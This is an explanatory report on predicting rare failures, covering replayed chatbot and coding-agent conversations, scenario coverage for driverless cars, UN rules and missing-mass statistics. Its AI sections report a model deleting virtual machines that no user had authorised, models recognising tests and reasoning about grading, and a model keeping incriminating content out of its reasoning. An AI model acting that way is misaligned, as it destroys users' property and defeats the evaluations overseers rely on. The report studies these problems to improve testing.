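Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies. Their ranking of the 11 models they could compare almost matched a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Ordinary chats may therefore offer some evidence of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common, minor faults may instead largely determine Petri's overall scores too.

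### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. Between user messages, an agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous, because the test is meant to find out whether the model deletes or leaks things it shouldn't.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. To test the result, they showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one replayed continuation of the same task and asked which was real. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would choose the replay half the time. At first it chose the replay only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the tool simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database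 of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

The original transcript helps most when the new model issues the same commands as the old one. The more its commands differ, the more the simulator has to invent, as with the recorded drive. For the later models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the judge chose the replay about 42% of the time. OpenAI was by then using a newer model as the judge, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the simulations had become less realistic.

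Replays of coding work have produced one forecast that agreed with later observation. The forecast was that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

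### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, and OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replay may also help with this problem, which larger tests do not solve.

Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

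| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Model stated it was in an alignment test | Model reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

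Scheming here means covertly working against the user or developer, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Two other conventional tests had detection rates of 98.9% and 99.5%. The model usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

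A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. A mathematics problem is easy to identify as a test question, but the model rarely thought about grading while solving one. The tests for scheming and reward hacking are more worrying because they are meant to show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

The experiment was also an easier test of replay than a real forecast would be, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. In a forecast for a new model, an older model will have written those replies, and the new one might detect the difference.

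During replays, newer models have more often expressed suspicion that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which was done by several models. These figures count only suspicion expressed in words, so they are not comparable with the 5% in the table.

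On the same tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced suspicion of a test. The difference should have shrunk if Astra had behaved well only because it suspected a test. This does not rule out suspicion that Astra never expressed, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

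Outside evaluators have become wary of good results for this reason. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning substantially about its test environment. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Transformer quotes Apollo, another outside evaluator, as saying that low rates of misbehaviour in Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, given the model's awareness of tests.

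### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI estimates that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one case. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

Discovering a new kind of failure takes more data than measuring a known one, because a single odd reply may not stand out. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed that the audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, finding nothing new ruled out only misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 replies. Misbehaviour just below that limit could occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies. They could test the audit on only one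 new misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which was relatively common, so the assumption has little support so far.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. Researchers at Anthropic have instead tried to extrapolate from the failures found in a test to rarer ones. Oversampling would still miss failures that the old conversations give the new model no chance to make. For example, if the new model is the first that can make payments, none of the old conversations will show its predecessor making one.

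## Measuring which situations have been tested

Developers can list the situations a system should handle and check which have been tested, instead of relying on a random sample of past use. Engineers use the term coverage for the share of relevant situations, or of their total probability, that the tests include.

### From an operating domain to scenarios

An operating domain such as "Phoenix streets, day and night, no snow" is too vague to measure how much of it has been tested. Engineers break it into attributes, such as weather, light and road type, and list possible values for each. The values for weather might be clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog and dust. PEGASUS, a German research project on testing driverless cars, sorted such attributes into layers: the road itself, signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, and weather and light. A later version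 added digital information, such as map data.

The AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicles, points out that outsiders cannot work out a system's complete domain by testing it, so the manufacturer has to supply this description. The standards body ASAM has proposed a machine-readable format for it, which would let simulation software check tests against the domain and its borders.

A scenario adds events to these conditions. Engineers usually describe a scenario at three levels of detail. The first is a sentence, such as "a car cuts in on a wet road at night". The second gives ranges, such as a gap of 2 to 50 metres between the cars. The third fixes every number, so a simulator can run it. Coverage depends on how finely the developer divides the ranges. If one category is "under 20 metres", a test at 19 metres counts as covering a gap of 3 metres, which is much more dangerous.

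Developers can check how complete a list of driving scenarios is by measuring what share of recorded driving time, and of the road users in the recordings, fits at least one scenario. The time and road users that fit none show what the list is missing.

### Counting combinations

Suppose a domain has ten attributes with five values each. The number of full combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At one minute per test, running them all would take one computer more than 18 years, and every further attribute would multiply the time by five. Testers therefore often settle for covering every pair of values, such as low sun with a wet road. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes from ten, and each choice allows 25 pairs of values. Counting triples works the same way:

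pairs: 45 × 5² = 1,125

triples: 120 × 5³ = 15,000

A single test sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, and 50 well-chosen tests are enough for any domain of this size. Covering every triple takes at least 125.

If a system fails whenever two particular values occur together, tests with pairwise coverage will trigger the failure at least once. The tests may miss failures that require three particular values. Fifty tests contain at most 6,000 of the 15,000 possible triples, so at least 60% remain untested.

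How much this matters depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a typical failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failure reports from several conventional programs. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 93% of the failures in a NASA database system, but only 70% of those in a web server. Including combinations of three conditions raised these shares to 98% and 89%, and no failure required more than six.

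These results may not carry over to a driving system, which receives images instead of a list of settings. Two images can lead to different decisions even if both show a wet road in low sun. If the car fails in a tenth of such cases, a single test of that pair of conditions will miss the problem 90% of the time. By the rule of three, 300 independent tests of a pair without a failure would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%. A developer could test every pair 300 times by repeating the set of 50 tests 300 times with new details each time, for 15,000 tests in all. That is a tiny fraction of the full combinations, but each bound would apply only to the pair's average failure rate across the other conditions in those tests.

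### Weighting by exposure and severity

Counting combinations treats a car cutting in on a clear day as equally important as a car coming the wrong way. Developers can instead weight each situation by exposure, meaning how often the system encounters it, or by severity, meaning how much harm a mistake would do. The invented figures below show how much the two weightings can differ.

| Situation | Times met per million miles | Chance that a mistake seriously injures someone | Share by exposure | Share by severity |
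|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 10,000 | 1% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 50 | 60% | 0.5% | 35.1% |
| Deep water on a fast road | 1 | 20% | 0.01% | 11.7% |
| Car coming the wrong way | 0.1 | 90% | 0.001% | 52.6% |

A team that had tested only cut-ins could report coverage of 99.5% or 0.6%. The 99.5% figure measures how rarely the car will meet an untested situation. The 0.6% figure is more useful to a team looking for the worst possible accidents, though it gives more than half the weight to a situation the car meets once in 10 million miles.

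One compromise is to weight each situation by exposure times severity, which would give cut-ins 77% of the weight. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, combines the two in a similar way and adds a rating for how easily people could avoid the harm. But the product is proportional to expected injuries only if the system makes mistakes equally often in every situation. If the car mishandled one cut-in in 100,000 and half of all floods, cut-ins would cause 0.001 serious injuries per million miles and floods 0.1, a hundred times as many. Expected injuries also depend on the failure rate *r*ₖ, which developers learn by testing, so they should change the weights as results come in and run at least a few tests of situations that look unimportant.

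### What the safety standards ask

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example when a working camera cannot see through fog. It sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers are expected to test the scenarios in area 2 and improve the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for scenarios in area 3, for instance by driving long distances on varied roads, and show that the remaining risk there is acceptably small. Each scenario they discover moves from area 3 to area 2. Coverage of a scenario list measures progress only on the known scenarios.

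A developer can also know about a hazard that its system fails to handle. Waymo already knew that flooding was a hazard when one of its cars drove on into real flood water.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The standard includes long lists of hazards and conditions that developers must address or justify excluding, and it requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a required number of miles or tests. Developers must also monitor the system in use and revise the argument when the evidence contradicts it.

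ISO 34502 is more specific about where scenarios come from. It has developers look separately for what could disrupt the car's perception (such as glare), its response to traffic (a sudden cut-in) and its physical control (ice). They then test the car on reasonably foreseeable combinations of these. The aim is for the car to avoid crashes that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented, not all crashes. Developers still have to decide which combinations are reasonably foreseeable.

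### The UN regulation

These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Binding rules are now close in many countries. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. One version, Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others.

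Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the membership at 62, so 13 would have to object. That is unlikely, since more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour.

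The regulation makes coverage part of the safety case. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the main clauses in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Manufacturers must explain how they chose their scenarios and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operating domain] coverage". Assessors check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's claims. The clauses distinguish normal driving, critical situations that require prompt action, and failures of the car's equipment.

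None of the quoted clauses sets a number. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says the draft relies on the safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A manufacturer could therefore propose pairwise coverage, exposure-weighted coverage or another measure, and the authority would have to judge whether it is "reasonable". As the weighting example shows, this choice can change the reported coverage from under 1% to over 99% with no additional tests.

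Officials have been working on guidance to narrow the choice. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills shown, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules. The Commission considered none of the four sufficient alone, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. In a companion proposal, the Commission encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they tested but, GlobalAutoRegs reports, removed a reference to statistical methods for judging sample size. A further proposal summarised on the site would let assessors name situations missing from a manufacturer's tests and ask for evidence on them, which would be a useful check on a manufacturer that had picked situations that were convenient to test. GlobalAutoRegs reports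 that a full guidance document went to the forum's November session.

The United States is not a member of the 1958 agreement, but it belongs to the other treaty, which has its own version of the rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country in that treaty is expected to start the process of adopting the rules but can decline if it gives reasons. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

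The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supported much of the draft but objected to importing it without independent checks. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after the vehicles are on the road. The organisation warned that a safety case nobody outside the company reviews could become a "documentation exercise". The risk is especially serious for coverage, because the company would choose the list, the weights and the target, and then judge its own results.

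### Coverage of the model and its data

Some researchers have tried to measure coverage without a list of situations, by looking inside the model. For conventional programs, testers often measure what share of the lines of code the tests run. This is little help with a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed **neuron coverage** in *DeepXplore*. Neurons are the network's small units, and each outputs a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues used this measure to guide a search that found thousands of errors in image classifiers, driving models and malware detectors.

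High neuron coverage is easy to reach. If each neuron responds to a tenth of all images, 50 random images will activate about 99.5% of the neurons on average, so a test of a million images would score barely higher than a test of 50. Neuron coverage also doesn't record which neurons are active together, much like a checklist that shows fog and darkness were each tested but not whether they were tested together.

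Zenan Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the errors found in such studies probably came from the search, which deliberately altered inputs to fool the model, and had little to do with coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly by adding a reward for neuron coverage to standard methods of generating difficult inputs. Higher coverage led to fewer detected failures, less natural images, and wrong answers concentrated in fewer categories. Targeting neuron coverage could therefore produce a worse test.

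Even for conventional software, coverage is an imperfect measure of how well tests find faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and planted faults in the code. Sets with higher code coverage caught more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. Developers can still use coverage to find untested code, but these results give little reason to treat high coverage as evidence that few faults remain.

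Measuring the data has worked better. A trained network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs tend to have similar representations. Researchers can estimate how densely the data fill each part of the space of possible representations. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo did this for objects that a lidar-based detector had found. They trained a second model to estimate the probability of each object's representation and defined rareness as the negative logarithm of that probability. An oddly shaped truck scores as rare even though its label, "vehicle", is common.

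The measure predicted where the detector would do badly. The share of objects the detector found was strongly correlated with how common they were, even when it was trained on fully labelled data. Jiang and colleagues then used rareness to decide which objects people should label, while software labelled the rest. When people labelled 13% of the data without this selection, the detector scored 0.436 for large vehicles, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they labelled the same share with the selection, it scored 0.571, close to the 0.602 it reached when people labelled everything.

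Jiang and colleagues also separated rare objects from hard ones. A pedestrian almost hidden behind a wall is hard to detect however many similar examples the model has seen, whereas more examples should help with an unusual truck. When several copies of a detector disagreed about an object, the researchers kept it as a rare case only if it was within 50 metres and had returned more than 200 lidar points.

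A tester can use the same method to compare a test set with recordings from the road and look for regions with many real cases but few tests, without having to name the situations in advance. But in unlabelled recordings, the method scores only objects that the detector has found, so an object the detector misses completely never receives a rareness score. And if the network represents two different things in the same way, such as shallow and deep water, tests of one will appear to cover the other.

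### Situations missing from the list

The main objection to coverage is that a list cannot contain a situation nobody thought of. Complete coverage can therefore look reassuring even when the worst hazards are untested. Before the San Francisco power cut, for example, a reasonable list would have included dark traffic signals, but probably not the number of Waymo cars requesting confirmation at once.

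If a developer added that as an eleventh attribute, with five values from "one car" to "the whole fleet", the number of pairs would rise from 1,125 to 1,375. All earlier tests had one car asking, so they would cover only 50 of the 250 new pairs. Pairwise coverage would fall from 100% to about 85%, even though the tests and the car had not changed.

A list can also omit problems that people have already thought of, as OpenAI's release tests did with sycophancy.

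Defenders of scenario lists reply that field data can extend them. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) includes accident records and developers' own experience among the sources of foreseeable scenarios, alongside risk analysis and synthetic variations. Adding an attribute also takes fairly little extra work if the developer only covers pairs. In the example, an added attribute creates 250 new pairs, compared with 39 million more full combinations.

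The UN rules support this process by requiring manufacturers to report serious events after deployment. Consumer Reports wants American reports to include the miles driven and to state whether the car was outside its operating domain and whether it had remote help. The last two details would help assessors find attributes missing from a list, and mileage would let them estimate exposure.

However, each company learns most from its own fleet. Balcombe's presentation suggested that manufacturers could build separate scenario databases first and merge them once they had more experience. Under its proposed terms, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, a UN task force set up in September 2026 can suggest ways to share information about scenarios but cannot propose a regulatory catalogue of them. A hazard that one company has already met could therefore remain missing from another company's list.

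Field data on the rarest situations also arrive slowly. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter a once-in-100-million-miles situation about every 25 weeks, and the first encounter could be the crash that testing was supposed to prevent. However, testers can use the rate at which new situations appear to estimate the total probability of those not yet on the list.

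## Estimating what has not yet been seen

Developers can use the number of kinds of situation seen only once to estimate how often new kinds will turn up. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 exceptions, and engineers have sorted them into 600 kinds, of which 150 have been seen once and 60 twice. The **missing mass** is the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen, which here is the chance that the next exception will be of a new kind.

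### The Good-Turing estimate

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of the missing mass, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ events recorded = 150 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5%

We can see why it works by setting aside one of the 10,000 exceptions at random. That exception would have been new to an engineer who had seen only the other 9,999 if none of them was of the same kind. This is true of exactly 150 exceptions, one for each kind seen once, so the chance is 1.5%. The next exception is in much the same position as the one set aside, so it also has about a 1.5% chance of being new. The fleet should therefore encounter a new kind about once in every 67 exceptions.

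*On species richness and rarefaction* sets out the algebra for ecologists. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that an exception is of kind *k*. The chance that *n* exceptions include none of kind *k* and the next one is of that kind is *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ. Summed over all kinds, this is the chance that the next exception is of a kind not yet seen. The average value of the **Good-Turing estimate** is a sum of almost identical terms, *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/*n*, or 0.01 percentage points in the example.

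Chance adds a larger error. If exceptions arrive independently, the standard error is roughly √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) ÷ *n*, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of kinds of exception seen once and twice. Here that is 0.16 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95% range of 1.2% to 1.8% for the missing mass.

A bound that holds for every possible distribution has to be looser. Combining the inequalities in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper that uses the missing mass to study why language models invent facts, gives a 95% upper bound of

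*f*₁/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 40 ÷ *n*) = 1.5% + 4.6% = 6.1%

Making the second term ten times smaller takes 100 times as many events. The bound is also cautious. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate is about 0.61/*n*, so the typical error in the example is 0.8 percentage points or less. But when the missing mass is very small, even a tiny error can be large relative to it. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution, however much data it has.

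### How many kinds are missing

A missing mass of 1.5% could consist of a few fairly common kinds or thousands of very rare ones. The **Chao1** formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, gives a minimum:

unseen kinds ≥ *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂) = 150² ÷ (2 × 60) = 187.5

The engineers should therefore expect at least 188 more kinds. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that all the rare kinds are equally rare, and that each appears *λ* times on average in 10,000 exceptions. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the number of kinds seen twice should be *λ*/2 times the number seen once. Since 60 kinds were seen twice and 150 once, *λ* is 0.8. The number seen once should also be *λ* times the number never seen, so the number never seen should be 150 ÷ 0.8, or 187.5. In practice some kinds are rarer than others, and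 the rarest mostly go unseen without adding much to either count, so the true number is usually higher.

By this estimate, the engineers have found at most 76% of the kinds of exception, although those kinds account for about 98.5% of all exceptions. Each missing kind would occur about once in 12,500 exceptions.

The minimum can be far too low. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) compared many such formulas on real and simulated data. Simple formulas based on the number of kinds seen once often gave accurate lower bounds, but they tended to underestimate the total when frequencies varied widely and the sample covered only 1% to 5% of the population. *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species* likewise concludes that when many rare species remain undetected, even the best methods can give a reliable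 minimum but not an accurate total.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both estimates to software testing. A program called a fuzzer fed random inputs to an image-processing library, and each path through the code counted as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had dropped to about 8 in 10 million. No input had crashed the library, and a crash would have counted as a new kind, so 8 in 10 million was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause the first crash.

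The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. Chao1 gave 6,371 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and Chao1 gave 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was probably much too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to give a minimum. It does so only on average, and only if the samples are independent. These samples were not independent, because the fuzzer used what it had already found to choose its next inputs.

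### Heavy tails

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds of event found against the number of events recorded. If the curve flattens, more data will eventually reveal every kind. With a **heavy tail**, there are so many rare kinds that those not yet seen still have a substantial combined probability even after a great deal of data.

Two imaginary fleets could both have produced the 10,000 exceptions in the example. The first has a light tail, with exactly 188 unseen kinds that are all equally rare. In the second, the number of kinds found grows as the fourth root of the number of exceptions, *n*:

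kinds found = 60 × *n*^(1/4)

The chance that the next exception is of a new kind is the slope of this curve, which is the number of kinds found divided by 4*n*. At 10,000 exceptions, that is 600 ÷ 40,000, or 1.5%, as before.

| Exceptions recorded | Kinds found, light tail | Kinds found, heavy tail | Chance the next is new, light tail | Chance the next is new, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 600 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
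| 20,000 | 703 | 714 | 0.67% | 0.89% |
| 40,000 | 770 | 849 | 0.14% | 0.53% |
| 160,000 | 788 | 1,200 | under 0.0001% | 0.19% |

Collecting sixteen times as much data completes the list of kinds of exception for the light-tailed fleet. For the heavy-tailed fleet, it doubles the number of kinds found but cuts the rate of new ones only eightfold. Another sixteenfold increase, to 2.56 million exceptions, would have the same effect, and the list would never be complete.

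The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. After 20,000 exceptions they differ by only 11 kinds, which could easily be due to chance. Böhme reports that ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the sample size, and the two fleets' curves diverge soon after that point.

### Koopman's argument

Developers usually make driverless cars safer by driving them until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor, has argued since *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of rare problems could keep this process from ever making the cars acceptably safe.

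In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at NASA, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. One is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing it meets each kind about ten times, and with luck its developers fix them all. The other is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. It also meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but nearly all are different, so its developers can fix only about 1% of the kinds. Afterwards the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

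The developers could use the Good-Turing estimate to work out which car they had. For the first car, almost every kind of surprise seen would have appeared more than once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%.

Both cars are hypothetical, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The result also depends heavily on how well fixes generalise. The example assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds instead fell into groups of 100 similar ones, and fixing one kind fixed its whole group, the same 1,000 surprises would lead to fixes for about 63% of the kinds, and the car would go 2.7 million miles between surprises. Koopman accepts that generalising from observed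 surprises helps, but argues that cars also need to detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation.

One reply is that large fleets encounter surprises faster. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineering mailing-list discussion, asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed a fleet of only 100 cars when it could be 100,000. If each of those 100,000 cars drove an hour a day at 25 mph, 250 days a year, the fleet would complete Koopman's billion miles in about 19 months. A million cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would encounter 90% of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in less than five years.

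That would shorten the wait without reducing the number of surprises. Even if developers perfectly fixed each kind of surprise after it appeared once, the cars would still have to meet about 90,000 surprises to find 90% of the kinds. Surprises can also arrive together. Koopman and two co-authors give the examples of floods, blizzards and Halloween costumes in a passage on the same blog as *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020). A larger fleet exposes more cars to such an event before anyone can fix the problem.

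The reply is stronger if most surprises end harmlessly. Koopman and Wagner point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that if near misses are much more common than crashes, fixing their causes can build confidence faster than losses accumulate.

Koopman's claim is harder to test in his more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he calls edge cases "the core problem" and defines them as anything under-represented in the training data. He adds that a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, unless its equipment is faulty. That makes the claim nearly true by definition. The 2018 version is more useful because a company can check it by counting how many of its new exceptions are the first of their kind.

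### From near misses to crashes

Good-Turing concerns kinds of event that nobody has seen. **Extreme value theory**, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a dataset, estimates the frequency of a known outcome that happens too rarely to count, such as a crash at a particular junction. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record, and researchers at Anthropic have applied it to prompts for language models.

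For traffic, researchers need a measure of how close each near miss came to a crash. A common one is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. It is zero in a crash. Researchers choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the closer encounters. For a high enough danger threshold, the theory predicts that the amount by which encounters exceed it will approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an encounter comes at least *y* seconds closer than the threshold is then

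(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* and the shape *ξ* come from fitting the curve to the near misses. Setting *y* to 1.5 gives the chance that an encounter under 1.5 seconds is a crash. Multiplying that chance by the expected number of such encounters in a year gives the expected number of crashes a year, without using crash records.

Small changes in the shape have a large effect. With a scale of 0.2 seconds, the formula gives:

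| Shape *ξ* | Expected crashes per 10,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 (exponential) | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 37 |

The standard error of the shape estimate is about 0.1 with 100 near misses and about 0.01 with 10,000. So 100 near misses would barely be enough to tell these rows apart.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, compared such predictions with real crash counts. They spent eight hours observing near misses between vehicles on crossing paths at 12 junctions with traffic lights, and used them to predict right-angle collisions. At seven of the 12, the prediction fell within the confidence interval calculated from past crashes. If the predictions had been exact, nearly all would have. Eight hours is very little data, though, and a simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation would match the precision of four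 years of crash counts.

Later results are mixed. Orsini used radar to measure near misses at 19 road sections, and the observed crash count was within the predicted interval at almost all of them. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* reports that an earlier study of freeway lane changes had a relatively high prediction error.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tried the method on simulated near misses at five junctions in Leeds. A neural network trained on real traffic controlled the simulated vehicles. When they analysed each of five simulation runs separately and averaged the results, the predictions for all five junctions fell within the 95% intervals from police records. When they pooled the runs, the predictions for three junctions did.

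These intervals are so wide that passing the test is only weak evidence that the method works. Police had recorded between one and eight crashes per junction in three years, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. The method did correctly identify the junction with the most crashes, without using any crash records. At another junction, the curve fitted to the pooled data ended before the time to collision reached zero, so the method predicted no crashes, although police had recorded two.

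Counting the simulated crashes directly worked much worse. At the junction with eight recorded crashes in three years, it gave an estimate of 47,304 a year. The network had presumably been trained on many real near misses but few or no crashes, which is a reason to extrapolate from the simulated near misses instead.

Researchers have also begun to use near misses recorded by automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that used them to estimate crash risk in real time on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

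Estimating crash rates from near misses assumes that crashes are a continuation of near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the assumption as behaviour smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* shows that it can fail even for data as simple as human height, where a normal curve fits most people well but underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest are. For a driverless car, the assumption is doubtful if near misses and crashes have different causes. Most near misses may occur when the car detects a pedestrian but brakes late, while the crashes occur when it never detects the pedestrian. More data on late braking would then not help estimate how often the car fails to detect pedestrians.

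### Changing conditions, sorting and severity

These estimates assume that future events come from the same distribution as past ones. *Coverage Driven Metrics* describes a self-driving test vehicle that misjudged the distance to kangaroos in Australia because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. An estimate of the missing mass based on exceptions from American roads would not have accounted for kangaroos. Past exceptions, like past mileage, can also become a poor guide after a software update.

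Clustering can distort the estimate even when nothing changes. If half of the 10,000 exceptions came from one storm and were all of a single common kind, the Good-Turing estimate would still be 1.5%. But 150 of the 5,000 exceptions outside the storm would each be the only one of its kind, so an exception on an ordinary day would have about a 3% chance of being a new kind.

The estimates also depend on how the engineers sort events. The estimated missing mass would be 100% if they treated every exception as unique, and zero if they put everything under "unexpected behaviour by another road user". Sorting mistakes can also create kinds that don't exist. Biologists have the same problem with DNA sequencing, where a single misread letter can look like a new species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes a correction for it. If 50 of the engineers'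 150 single sightings were mislabelled examples of common kinds, the missing mass would be 1.0% instead of 1.5%, and the minimum number of unseen kinds would fall from 188 to 84.

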